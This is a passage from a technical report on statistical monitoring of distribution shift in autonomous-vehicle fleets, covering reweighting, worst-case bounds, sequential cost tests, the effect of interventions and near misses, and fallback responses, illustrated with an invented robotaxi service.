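where n is the number of trips so far and N_1 is the number of scenario types that have occurred exactly once. Suppose engineers sort the unassessed trips among the first 10,000 and find 12 types that occurred once each, such as a carnival, a escaped horse and a fallen crane. The chance that the next trip brings another new type is then about 0.12%, or roughly one trip in 830.

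The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide scenarios into types. If they count every street carnival as a separate type, N_1 goes up, so they need to fix the sorting rules in advance. The estimate also assumes that trips are independent and come from an unchanged mix. A fleet that moves to a new city may meet new types of scenario much more often than its old record suggests, so the operator should start a separate count there.

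## How does a changed mix translate into a revised safety cost?

When a monitor detects a change in scenario frequencies, the operator needs to know whether expected cost is still within budget. The total variation distance is not enough to determine this because it does not include class costs. The table shows four shifts from the invented robotaxi service's certified profile. In each one, 14% of trips move out of ordinary traffic, so the total variation distance is 0.14.

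| Where the trips go | Expected cost | Within the budget of 0.010? |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.0073 | Yes |
| Roadworks | 0.0101 | No, but only just over |
| Roadworks (6%) and unlit signals (8%) | 0.0141 | No |
| Unlit signals | 0.0171 | No |

An operator who suspended service whenever the distance reached 0.10 would stop the fleet in the changed city, where roadworks and unlit signals both increase, but also during a wet season that leaves plenty of margin. Replacing an ordinary trip with one in heavy rain adds 0.008 to expected breaches, while replacing it with a trip past an unlit signal adds 0.078.

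### The worst case at a given distance

Distance does limit how far expected cost can rise. If the mean cost c_i of each class stays the same and the frequencies change from p_i to q_i, then

J′ − J = Σ (q_i − p_i) c_i

Some classes gain frequency and others lose it. The gains add up to the distance ε, and so do the losses. Cost rises most when all the gains go to the costliest class and all the losses come from the cheapest, so

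J′ ≤ J + ε(c_max − c_min)

For the invented service, c_max − c_min is 0.080 − 0.002 = 0.078, and the margin below budget is 0.010 − 0.0062 = 0.0038. The largest shift that is safe in any direction is therefore 0.0038/0.078, or about 0.049. At a distance of 0.14, the bound is 0.0171. This is exact if every extra trip passes an unlit signal, but it is far too high for the wet season.

*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) proves a general version of this inequality that uses the range of individual outcomes instead of class averages. A trip costs either 0 or 1, so the range is 1 and the safe distance would shrink to 0.0038. Dividing trips into classes gives a much more useful limit, but only if the mean cost within each class stays the same.

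The general version also covers a mix that keeps changing. Over a long period, average cost rises by at most the average distance times the range. If the invented fleet spent half the year at a distance of 0.08 and the other half at its certified profile, its yearly average would be at most 0.0093, which is within budget, but its expected cost during the half at 0.08 could reach 0.0124. The approval therefore needs to specify the period over which the budget applies.

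Some monitors report relative entropy instead of distance. Relative entropy determines how fast evidence accumulates in a sequential test. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) combines the same worst-case inequality with Pinsker's inequality, a standard conversion which states that the distance is at most the square root of half the relative entropy. For the invented city, this upper bound is 0.24 while the true distance is 0.14, so an operator who has the class counts should calculate the distance directly.

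The limit of 0.049 also assumes that J and the class costs are known. Suppose the certification tests recorded 16 breaches on 200 trips past unlit signals. The 95% upper bound on that class's mean cost is then about 0.12, the upper bound on J is about 0.0077, and the distance limit falls to about 0.02. Chance alone produces an average distance of 0.014 over 1,000 trips, so many windows would come close to the limit without any shift. The worst-case bound is useful for dismissing small shifts measured over many trips, but for larger shifts the operator has to consider which classes have grown.

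### Reweighting the certification results

An operator who has counted the new frequencies can combine them with the class costs from certification:

Ĵ′ = Σ q_i ĉ_i

Here ĉ_i is the average cost observed in class i. This needs no new test driving. If the trips are independent and each costs 0 or 1, the variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(Ĵ′) = Σ q_i² ĉ_i(1 − ĉ_i)/n_i

where n_i is the number of certification trips in class i. Suppose the 10,000 certification trips followed the certified profile and produced exactly the expected number of breaches.

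| Scenario class | Certification trips | Breaches | Share of variance, certified profile | Share of variance, changed city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 8,000 | 16 | 27% | 2% |
| Heavy rain | 1,200 | 12 | 20% | 3% |
| Roadworks | 600 | 18 | 29% | 15% |
| Unlit signals | 200 | 16 | 25% | 80% |

The variance depends on the square of each frequency, so making unlit signals five times as common multiplies their contribution to the variance by 25. The standard error of the whole estimate rises from 0.0008 to 0.0021, and four-fifths of the variance now comes from 200 trips.

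In the changed city, the estimate of 0.0141 has a 90% confidence interval of roughly 0.0106 to 0.0177. Even the lower end is over budget, so the operator can act on the estimate. Smaller shifts are harder to judge. If unlit signals replaced ordinary traffic until they made up 6% of trips, the estimate would be 0.0093, but its 95% upper bound would be about 0.0115, which is over budget, so the controller would no longer pass certification. It would first fail when unlit signals reached about 4.5% of trips, while the estimate itself would not go over budget until about 7%.

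The new frequencies are estimates too. If they come from 100 independent trips, they raise the standard error in the changed city from 0.0021 to 0.0032, but with 1,000 trips they raise it only to 0.0023. Counting more traffic therefore helps at first, but soon the main uncertainty is how the controller behaves at unlit signals, which counting those signals cannot reduce.

### Rare classes with no recorded failures

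When a class has no recorded failures, the variance formula understates the uncertainty. Six trips without a failure give an estimated cost and variance of zero, although six trips are very little evidence of safety. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, solve this problem for systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. Such a system has to pass thousands of tests without a failure, and each test simulates a demand, which is an event the system must respond to. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, note that a single trip by an autonomous vehicle can also count as a demand.

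After n_i failure-free tests in each class, the failure probability under the new frequencies is, with confidence 1 − α, at most

B = max(q_i/n_i) × ln(1/α)

where the maximum is over all classes. If the tests followed the new frequencies exactly, this is the familiar 3/N at 95% confidence. Otherwise the bound grows by the largest ratio of new frequency to tested frequency. A clean record limits the total failure probability, but whatever remains could all lie in the class with the fewest tests relative to its use.

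Unlit signals are five times as common in the invented city as in the certified profile. For a controller with 10,000 clean certification trips, the bound would therefore rise from 0.0003 to 0.0015, as if only 2,000 of those trips counted. The 2,000 would include all 200 trips past unlit signals but only 1,320 of the 8,000 trips in ordinary traffic.

The effect can be much larger for very rare classes. In an example by Bishop and Povyakalo, a system passes 3,000 tests, which gives a 95% bound of 0.001, but only six of those tests are in the rarest of five classes. If that class rises from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, the bound becomes 0.051 by the formula and 0.040 by an exact calculation. Adding 300 tests in the rare class would have limited the worst-case bound to 0.0022. Adding 300 tests in every class, which increases the total by half, would have kept it at 0.001 as long as no class gained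 more than ten percentage points.

Their general rule is to add N × Δ tests in a class to prepare for a rise of Δ in its frequency. For the invented service, 800 extra trips past unlit signals would cover a rise from 2% to 10%. The failure-free bound does not apply to the invented controller, because it had breaches, but the extra trips would still reduce the standard error in the changed city from 0.0021 to 0.0013. They would not bring the controller back within budget, because its true safety cost there is too high.

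### When the classes themselves change

Reweighting uses the old mean cost of each class, so it fails when those costs change. Suppose a tenth of the invented service's heavy-rain trips are in downpours, with a mean cost of 0.055, and the rest have a mean cost of 0.005. The class average is then 0.010, the certified value. If four-fifths of heavy-rain trips are later in downpours, the class average rises to 0.045 and the service's expected cost rises to 0.0104, which is over budget. The reweighted estimate stays at 0.0062 because heavy rain still accounts for 12% of trips.

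Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested both kinds of shift on software that sorts customers' requests by intent. The software answers only when it seems reliable enough, and the target is for at least 90% of its answers to be correct. They began by changing only the frequency of requests that fit none of the known intents. When these made up 30% of the total, the old settings gave 75.3% correct answers. Three repairs, two of them for this shift, had the following effects:

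| Shift | Repair | Correct answers | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| More unfamiliar requests | Reweighting with the true frequencies | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| More unfamiliar requests | Reweighting with estimated frequencies | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| New errors on the same requests, 5% severity | Fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |

Reweighting met the target with the correct frequencies but not with estimated ones. Even with the correct frequencies, the software had to decline more than half of all requests.

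For the other shift, Priye and colleagues left the requests unchanged and turned some confident, correct answers into errors. Reweighting could not help because the distribution of inputs had not changed. With fresh labels, the software met its target again at 5% severity, but at 10% no version could pass and the software answered nothing. At 2.5% severity, a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected the shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. These errors were artificial and the task was not driving, so the percentages will not carry over to a robotaxi.

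An operator can sometimes turn a within-class shift into a scenario-frequency shift by dividing the class. If downpours had their own class, the operator could detect their increase by counting them, and reweighting would give the correct cost of 0.0104. But the operator would have only 120 certification trips from which to estimate that class's cost, and that estimate alone would contribute a standard error of 0.0020.

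Certifying every small class separately takes still more data. Priye and colleagues calculate the number of examples needed for an 80% chance of showing that an error rate is below 10%. If the true rate is 5%, one group needs 179 examples, while fifty groups need 450 each. If the true rate is 9%, the fifty groups need 13,407 each. Dividing classes also cannot help with a condition nobody anticipated, such as a new type of barrier at roadworks.

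Fresh measurements can deal with changes that reweighting misses. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) shows this for electricity grids, where operators check whether losing any one line would overload another. Fully checking every line takes too long, so operators use a fast approximation to choose which cases to skip. Manoharan used past data to set a skipping rule, with a limit of 15% on the share of skipped cases that are dangerous. When the largest test grid came under unusual stress, that share reached 67%, because cases with the same approximate score had become more dangerous.

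Manoharan ran the full check on a random sample of current cases and used the results to reset the rule. Weighting the old data would have required knowing how the new conditions differed. The share of unchecked cases that were dangerous fell to 1%, but this required running 47% of the full checks. A robotaxi fleet could similarly measure safety cost on a random sample of recent trips.

### Borrowing evidence from other cities

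A fleet that enters a new city may know neither the scenario frequencies nor the class costs there. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, tries to estimate its crash rate from cities with similar ODDs. The starting point is credibility theory, which insurers use when a customer has too little history to set a price. The estimate for a city is

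Z × (its own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the overall rate)

where the credibility weight Z increases with the amount of local data. Jang applied this to 648 crashes reported to NHTSA by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, between June 2025 and April 2026. They correspond to about 116 million miles and an overall rate of 5.59 crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

| City | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Credibility weight | Combined estimate |
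|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Less than half of the estimate for Phoenix comes from the city's own record, even though that record covers about 47 million miles. A separate model accounts for ODD similarity, which does not affect these weights. The model learns how alike two cities are from road layouts, population data and human drivers' crashes, and lets similar cities influence each other's estimates more.

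So far, the similarity measure has not improved predictions. Jang predicted each city's crashes from the other three and scored the results by log-likelihood, where a number closer to zero is better. The similarity model scored −30.2, and a model that treated all cities as equally alike scored −28.2. Both did far better than a single rate for every city, which scored −133.2. Jang's simulations suggest that the similarity model would need about twelve cities to show an advantage reliably, if it has one.

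There are also reasons to doubt the estimates. The model gives Phoenix and Austin a similarity of 0.91 out of 1, yet they have the lowest and highest crash rates of the four cities. Some of that gap may come from the mileage figures, because Jang split the total mileage according to each city's share of all miles driven through 2025, which understates recent mileage where the fleet was growing fastest.

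The model predicts between 0.68 and 1.18 crashes per million miles for new services in Miami, Boston and Denver, far below the rate in any of the four existing cities. The formula for a new city appears to leave out the effect of the software version. For the version involved in about 99% of the crashes, that effect multiplies the rate by about six, so including it would raise the predictions to roughly 4 to 7 crashes per million miles. Even an accurate prediction would not show whether a city has a harder mix of scenarios or the controller performs worse in the same ones, because a city-wide crash rate combines both effects.

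### Approving a controller for many mixes

An authority could also approve a controller for a whole set of profiles, so that a shift within the set needs no new calculation. If Q is the set, the requirement becomes

max Σ q_i c_i ≤ d, over all mixes q in Q

Expected cost is a weighted sum, so a controller that meets the budget under two profiles also meets it under every blend of them. Suppose the hypothetical operator wants approval for both the certified profile and the changed city. If the other class costs stay the same, the operator must reduce the mean cost at unlit signals from 0.080 to about 0.038. To cover every mix within a distance of 0.14 of the certified profile, the operator must reduce it to about 0.035.

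The strictest option is to set a limit for each class separately. Yang and colleagues propose this for safety-critical classes, requiring the upper bound on the rate of unsafe actions to be below the limit in every class. Good results in an easy class then cannot make up for bad results in a hard one, and the limit holds for any mix of the assessed classes. The invented controller would fail such a test with a limit of 0.010, because its mean costs at roadworks and unlit signals are 0.030 and 0.080.

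A wider set means fewer alarms, but the controller may have to perform worse to qualify. In a hypothetical comparison by Yang and colleagues, one warehouse robot model succeeds at 94% of its tasks and takes 12 unsafe actions in 1,000 trials near people. Another succeeds at 91% and takes two. A limit of 1% on unsafe actions rules out the more productive model, which is also too slow to respond. For a robotaxi, the lost performance might be longer trips, because the car drives very slowly through every dark junction.

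Robust constrained reinforcement learning builds this requirement into training. In the method of Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, the designer specifies a set of possible environments, and the policy has to satisfy its constraint in all of them. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Find the environment in which the current policy earns the least reward.
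2. Adjust the policy slightly to earn more there.
3. Find the environment in which the current policy does worst on the constraint.
4. Move the adjusted policy to the nearest one that satisfies the constraint there, using an approximation based on the current policy.

On two of three small test problems, this was the only one of the three methods compared that met the constraint. All three methods met it on the third problem. In a simulated navigation task with added noise, the robust policy met its constraint and earned much more reward than two standard constrained methods.

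Sun and colleagues do not report how much reward their policy loses under normal conditions. It can't earn more there than the best policy designed only for those conditions, because it has to satisfy additional constraints. The loss could be large, since their set of possible conditions allows the worst response to each action in each situation independently. A car trained this way might prepare for every road surface to be slippery at once, even if that never happens.

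Their environments also differ in how the world responds to actions, while the frequencies of starting situations stay fixed. This variation protects more directly against changes within a class than against an increase in roadworks. *TCRL* (2026) addresses another kind of change by training policies against disturbances to their observations that are correlated over time. To protect against shifts in scenario frequencies, a developer would have to include different scenario mixes in the training set.

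The operator also has to keep counting scenarios after a robust approval, because the approval covers only a limited set of scenario mixes. Suppose the invented controller's mean cost at unlit signals falls to 0.038, which is low enough for the changed city. If a longer power failure then put unlit signals on 20% of trips, again replacing ordinary traffic, expected cost would still rise to about 0.0135.

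## Can the safety cost be monitored directly?

Reweighting gives the correct expected cost for a new scenario mix only if the certified cost of each class is still accurate. An operator can avoid this assumption by recording the safety cost of every trip and testing whether the average is still within budget.

Such a test should not respond to harmless shifts, such as the wet season that leaves the invented robotaxi service within budget. It can also detect a shift within a class, such as heavier downpours inside the heavy-rain class, because it doesn't use the classes. But it relies only on trips that have already gone wrong, which are rare.

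### Testing a guaranteed bound

For robots, this approach goes back to *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* by Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021). They train a policy along with an upper bound on its expected cost, then compare the bound with the costs in new environments. If those costs are clearly higher than the bound, the new environments probably differ from the training ones in a way that affects the task.

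The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), which limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. The designer starts with a probability distribution P₀ over possible policies, chosen before seeing any training data. Training on m environments turns P₀ into a new distribution P, and the designer draws a single policy π from P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

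C_D(π) ≤ C_S(π) + √R, with R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m/(δ/2)³)]/(2m)

Here C_D is the expected cost over all environments of the kind used in training, and C_S is the average cost in the m training environments. Each cost lies between 0 and 1. D₂, the Rényi divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution over policies. The margin √R grows with D₂ and shrinks as m increases.

This bound is too loose for a small budget. With 10,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the margin is at least 0.033, even if training didn't change the distribution. The invented service's certified cost is only 0.0038 below its budget, and shrinking the margin to that size would take at least 800,000 environments.

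Farid and colleagues use the bound, written C̄ below, in two detectors. Both look at the average cost C′ over n new environments. One detector limits the p-value, the chance of an average this high if expected cost has not risen. When C′ is above C̄,

p ≤ exp(−2n(C′ − C̄)²)

The other detector subtracts a margin for chance and raises an alarm if the result is positive:

ΔC = C′ − C̄ − √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n))

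Its false-alarm probability is at most δ + δ′. Both detectors can also report that cost is no higher than in training, or that the evidence is too weak to decide.

In one experiment, a robot arm learned to pick up mugs in simulation, with a cost of 1 for each failed grasp and a bound of 0.10. When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, the detectors raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and three on the real arm. If four out of four grasps fail, for example, the p-value is at most exp(−2 × 4 × 0.9²), or about 0.0015.

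The other experiment used a drone that steers around obstacles using a depth image. In the simulated tests, the cost was 0 if the drone stayed at least 500 mm from every obstacle, and rose towards 1 as it came closer. The researchers changed the layout to four randomly placed obstacles, which left the expected cost almost the same. Two standard out-of-distribution detectors, which look only at the network's output, flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the cost-based detectors flagged 0.1%.

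The real drone also flew in wind from a fan. The depth image doesn't show wind, so a detector that relies on the network's output could not have detected it, but the cost-based detectors raised an alarm when the fan was at full strength, with wind of about 5 metres per second. They were less successful when the researchers narrowed the gaps between obstacles. After ten flights, the p-value detector had reached only about 81% confidence, short of the 95% needed for an alarm.

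A few trials are therefore enough only when cost rises a lot. Both detectors rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for how rare the costs are. In the invented city, where expected cost is 0.0141, the detectors would need about 137,000 trips to show at δ = 0.01 that expected cost exceeds 0.010. Both also test a single batch of trials, and Farid and colleagues leave continuous monitoring to future work.

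### Using the pattern within an episode

In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) looked for falling rewards instead of rising costs. A simple test averages the rewards in recent episodes, but rewards vary much more at some moments of an episode than at others, and the noise at those moments can hide a drop elsewhere.

Their test uses recorded normal episodes to estimate a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how rewards at different moments vary together. It then calculates a weighted sum of the new rewards x,

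s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x

where 1 is a list of ones, and raises an alarm if s falls below a threshold. Suppose an episode has two independent rewards, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. The test gives the steadier reward a hundred times as much weight. If both rewards drop by the same small amount, it needs about 25 times fewer episodes than a test on their plain average.

To set the threshold, Greenberg and Mannor draw whole episodes at random from the recorded data and string them together into thousands of imaginary runs. They choose the threshold that would raise an alarm in 5% of these runs. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within each episode, but it assumes that the episodes are independent of each other.

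The method was tested on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-legged "cheetah" run, and making a humanoid walk. It detected every increase in the penalty for using the motors, usually within a few episodes. A test on the plain average missed the change in the pendulum task even when the penalty tripled.

An alarm from this method doesn't always mean that total performance has fallen. With a shorter pendulum, the weighted test raised alarms even though the average reward had gone up, because rewards fell at the most heavily weighted moments. Greenberg and Mannor regard this as useful early warning, but for an operator with a budget on total cost, the shift would be harmless. With a longer pendulum, some rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, which could hide the deterioration. Running the weighted test alongside two ordinary ones made detection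 more reliable.

### Tracking the average continuously

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test that an operator can check after every observation. It calculates an upper bound U on the model's original expected cost from held-out data. In service, it calculates a lower bound L_t on the current expected cost, which is valid at all times t together with a stated probability. It raises an alarm when

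L_t > U + ε

where ε is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two bounds. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds that adapt to the observed variance detect harmful shifts sooner than Hoeffding's inequality does.

The method was tested on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a ten-point increase in its error rate tolerated. The digits were blurred, overlaid with zigzags, or slightly shifted and distorted. The last change is arguably the least troublesome for a person, but it was the only one that consistently set off the alarm. In a test on colour photographs with three levels of fog, only the thickest fog did so. In both tests, how different the images looked to a person would have been a poor guide to the harm.

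If conditions keep changing, the test tracks the average expected cost since monitoring began, so a good early record can hide a later problem. If the invented service ran for 10,000 trips at its certified cost of 0.0062 and then moved to 0.0141, its average since launch would not pass 0.010 until about 9,300 trips later. Evidence of a violation could not begin to accumulate before then.

### Betting against the budget

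Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current expected cost instead of the average since launch. They use the same betting idea as the sequential tests on scenario frequencies, with the same alarm threshold of 1/δ. After each episode, the monitor multiplies its evidence by

1 + λ(z − d)

where z is the observed cost, d is the budget, and λ sets the size of the bet.

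Each cost must lie between 0 and 1, and the operator must learn it after the episode. The monitor must choose λ using only earlier episodes and keep it between 0 and 1/d, so that the evidence can't become negative. If every episode's expected cost, given everything that happened before it, is at most d, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ. This holds even if the costs are dependent, and however conditions change.

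The phrase "given everything that happened before it" matters for a robotaxi service. Suppose a power cut leaves traffic signals unlit on half of one evening's trips. The expected cost of those trips is at least 0.040, so an alarm that evening would not count as false, even if the average for the year is well within budget. An operator whose budget applies to a yearly average would need a different test or a rule for such evenings.

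Timans and colleagues set λ from the average and variance of recent costs. The bet is zero while the recent average is below the limit, and larger when the average is high and steady. They compared this with raising an alarm whenever the average over a recent window passed the limit. They set both the error-rate limit and δ to 10%, and monitored about 100 settings of each model at once. The table shows the average delay, in observations, after the true error rate passed the limit.

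| Task | Delay, recent average | Delay, betting | Settings where the recent average gave too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting unfamiliar images as they became more common | 77 | 349 | 71% |
| Classifying land use in satellite images from later years | 137 | 239 | 3% |
| Predicting wear in a ship's turbine | 146 | 394 | 9% |

The betting monitor was slower than a simple average in all three tasks, but it raised no false alarms in any of the 50 runs per task. The simple average reacts faster partly because it also responds to random variation.

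These tests used a 10% limit and windows as short as 50 observations. With a 1% limit, a window of 50 trips would be too short, because even in the changed city about half of such windows would contain no breach, and in those cases the monitor would bet nothing.

Timans and colleagues also show that the delay can grow with the length of the quiet period before the shift, as it does for frequency tests without restarts. With a fixed λ suited to the invented city, 10,000 trips at the certified cost before the shift would increase the delay from about 6,000 trips to about 33,000. Restarts would reduce this delay too.

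### The delay from rare costs

For costs of 0 or 1, the best fixed bet makes the logarithm of the evidence grow on average by

K = J ln(J/d) + (1 − J) ln((1 − J)/(1 − d))

per trip, where J is the true expected cost. In the invented city, with J = 0.0141 and d = 0.010, the best λ is 0.41. Each breach multiplies the evidence by 1.41, and each trip without one multiplies it by 0.996. K is about 0.00075, so at δ = 0.01 the average delay is ln(100)/0.00075, or about 6,000 trips.

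The frequency test needs only 40 to 55 trips because unlit signals become five times as common. Expected safety cost is only 41% over budget, so the excess takes more trips to detect. Over 6,000 trips, the expected count is about 85 breaches against a budget of 60, and a count like this typically varies by about eight by chance alone. A fleet making 2,000 trips a day would need three days to raise the cost alarm.

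The table is for a shift that starts at launch, with δ = 0.01 and each test using the best bet for that shift. The comparison differs for other shifts.

| Shift | Expected cost | Frequency test | Cost test |
|---|---|---|---|
| More heavy rain | 0.0073 | About 60 trips | At most a 1% chance of any alarm |
| More roadworks and unlit signals | 0.0141 | About 40 trips | About 6,000 trips |
| Heavier downpours within the heavy-rain class | 0.0104 | At most a 1% chance of any alarm | About 580,000 trips |

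The frequency test shows whether the mix has changed, but the operator must also trust the certified class costs to conclude that the service is over budget. The cost test shows whether the service is over budget, whatever the reason, but it needs far more trips when the excess is small. If the expected cost were 0.020, twice the budget, the delay would fall to about 1,200 trips.

Testing for a rise above the certified cost is faster than testing against the budget. The certification tests gave an upper bound of about 0.008 on expected cost. After about 2,400 trips in the changed city, the operator could show that expected cost had risen above 0.008. This would be evidence that something had changed for the worse, but not that the service was over budget.

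Testing each class separately detects the heavier downpours much sooner. The certification tests recorded 12 breaches in 1,200 heavy-rain trips, which gives an upper bound of about 0.016 on the mean cost for that class. If the mean cost rose to 0.045, a test of that class alone would need about 330 heavy-rain trips to detect the rise, even with the false-alarm allowance shared equally among four classes. That is about 2,800 trips overall, compared with 580,000 for the test on the whole service. The operator would still need to count scenarios, because separate class tests can't detect a change in the mix.

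### Outcomes hidden by interventions

A cost test needs to know how each episode ended. If a safety driver brakes or a backup system takes over, nobody observes what the learned controller would have done next. Yang and colleagues deal with this by reporting a completion range. If k of n episodes ended badly and m others are unresolved because of an intervention, the share of bad outcomes in the sample lies in the range

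[k/n, (k + m)/n]

In their example, 500 episodes have no known adverse outcomes and 12 unresolved ones, so the adverse outcome rate in the sample is between 0 and 0.024. This range accounts only for the missing outcomes, so the operator still has to allow for sampling error. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 0.006 if none of the 12 outcomes were adverse and about 0.039 if all of them were. With a budget of 0.010, the unresolved outcomes therefore determine whether the upper bound is within budget.

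Interventions can also prevent a sequential test from detecting an unsafe controller. The controller in the invented city would breach its protective distance on about 141 of every 10,000 trips. If remote staff prevented 50 of these breaches, the operator would record 91, which is within the budget of 100, and the test would probably never raise an alarm. Counting every intervention as a breach could instead cause false alarms. At the certified cost, the controller causes 62 breaches per 10,000 trips, so 38 cautious interventions would use up the rest of the budget even if none was necessary.

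The correct count depends on what the approval covers. If it covers the whole service, including the staff, a prevented breach adds no safety cost, so the correct count is 91. If it covers only the controller, prevented breaches count and the controller is over budget. An authority therefore needs to state which it has approved.

Reviewers can sometimes work out how an episode would have ended without the intervention, for instance by replaying it in a simulator. Yang and colleagues accept this only if the reviewers can justify their assumptions. Calling an intervention precautionary doesn't show that the outcome would have been safe. The operator should also track the intervention rate and record human takeovers, automatic fallbacks and emergency stops separately. A rising rate can mean that the controller is encountering problems more often, that staff have become more cautious, or that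 reporting rules have changed.

### Near misses as earlier signals

The more common an event is, the sooner a test can detect a change in its rate. Suppose again that one in 4,000 breaches causes an injury, and that for every breach there are ten close approaches at a somewhat greater distance. If all three rates rise by the same proportion, the cost test's delay is shortest for close approaches, much longer for breaches, and by far the longest for injuries.

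| Event | Rate at the budget | Rate in the changed city | Trips to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 2.5 per million trips | 3.5 per million trips | About 25 million |
| Breach of protective distance | 1% of trips | 1.41% of trips | About 6,000 |
| Close approach | 10% of trips | 14.1% of trips | About 550 |

At 2,000 trips a day, a test based on injuries would take about 34 years. The safety cost in the example already measures near misses, since most breaches hurt nobody. The drone's safety cost did too, and because it varied with distance, even a flight without a collision provided some information.

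Near misses can substitute for harm as a measure only if the proportion that cause injury stays the same, and a shift in scenario frequencies can change that proportion. Suppose one in 4,000 breaches at unlit signals causes an injury, but only one in 16,000 elsewhere, perhaps because cars cross dark junctions at speed. In the changed city, breaches would be 2.3 times as common as under the certified profile, but injuries would be 3.5 times as common. The risk of injury from a breach has not changed in any class, but unlit signals account for a larger share of breaches. An operator who watched only total breaches would therefore underestimate the increase in harm.

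The link can also change within a class. Yang and colleagues describe a robot that must keep 1.90 metres from a person so that it can stop in time. If its brakes weaken, its reactions slow by 60 milliseconds and its sensors become less precise, the required distance grows to 2.86 metres. A measured distance of 2.0 metres would satisfy the original rule but would now be 0.86 metres too short. An operator who counts near misses should therefore recalculate the protective distance from current measurements of braking, reaction time and sensor error.

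A monitor can also predict failures instead of waiting for actual costs. Farid and colleagues proposed detecting shifts from predicted costs as future work. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained a predictor that uses a robot's recent observations to warn if the current policy is about to fail. They use PAC-Bayes theory to limit both missed failures and false warnings, and a designer can accept more false warnings to reduce missed failures.

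An operator could count these warnings across a fleet as an early measure of the safety cost. But the limits on the predictor's errors hold only for new environments drawn from the same distribution as its training environments. After a shift, a rise in warnings could mean that the controller is failing more often or that the predictor has become less accurate. To tell which, the operator would have to compare the warnings with actual breaches, and it takes time to record enough breaches.

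## What should happen after an alarm?

A robotaxi that is about to leave its ODD has seconds to respond. A shift in scenario frequencies takes dozens or thousands of trips to detect, and no single car can correct it. So the operator has to decide what the fleet should do, and an engineer usually has time to examine the evidence first. Stopping every car immediately because unlit signals have become more common would strand passengers on ordinary streets, where the controller works well.

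| Response | Who starts it | Suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed or larger margins | Vehicle or operator | Weaker sensors, a riskier class | Longer trips |
| Simpler verified controller | Vehicle | Failure of a learned component | Handles fewer situations |
| Minimal risk condition | Vehicle | Imminent ODD exit | Can block traffic |
| Remote assistance | Vehicle, then staff | One confusing scene | Needs staff and a connection |
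| Excluding routes or weather | Operator | A costly class that has become common | Refused or longer trips |
| Suspending service | Operator | Widespread or unexplained danger | No service |

### Slowing down or changing controller

A car should be able to stop within the distance its sensors cover, a requirement that Czarnecki, in *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, calls assured clear distance ahead. If r is the detection range, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration, the speed v has to satisfy

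v × t + v²/(2a) ≤ r

A vehicle that reacts in 1 second and brakes at 4 m/s² can travel at up to 88 km/h and still stop within a detection range of 100 metres, but only 52 km/h if the range falls to 40 metres. In *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, Guo used reinforcement learning to train a speed controller that keeps the braking distance within the detection range. The controller improved safety margins in Guo's experiments, but it is a second learned controller, and the evidence for it can become outdated too.

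Slower driving could also bring the invented robotaxi service back within budget after its harmful shift, if the lower speed reduced the mean cost at unlit signals to about 0.038. The operator would need new tests to show this, because the certified costs apply only to driving at normal speed.

If the learned controller itself is in doubt, the car can switch to a simpler one. In the Simplex architecture, a decision module switches control from a high-performance controller to a high-assurance one when the system approaches an unsafe state. The simpler controller is easier to verify partly because it does less. For example, one that brakes for any solid object in its path might brake for a plastic bag and have no rule for crossing a dark junction.

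*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) combines several fallbacks in a parcel-delivery vehicle with five modes: full autonomy, limited autonomy, remote driving, driving by a person on board, and an emergency stop. A monitor checks that the camera image is sharp and that no obstacle is inside a safe zone, which it calculates from speed and steering angle. If either check fails, the vehicle brakes. A human safety driver can then select limited autonomy, in which the vehicle drives more slowly with a smaller safe zone. The researchers tried the system on a model car and on a full-size vehicle at a test track.

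The available hardware limits these choices. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) point out in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* that a car expected to keep driving after a fault may need different hardware from one that only has to stop. Developers therefore have to choose the fallback while designing the car.

### Stopping and asking for help

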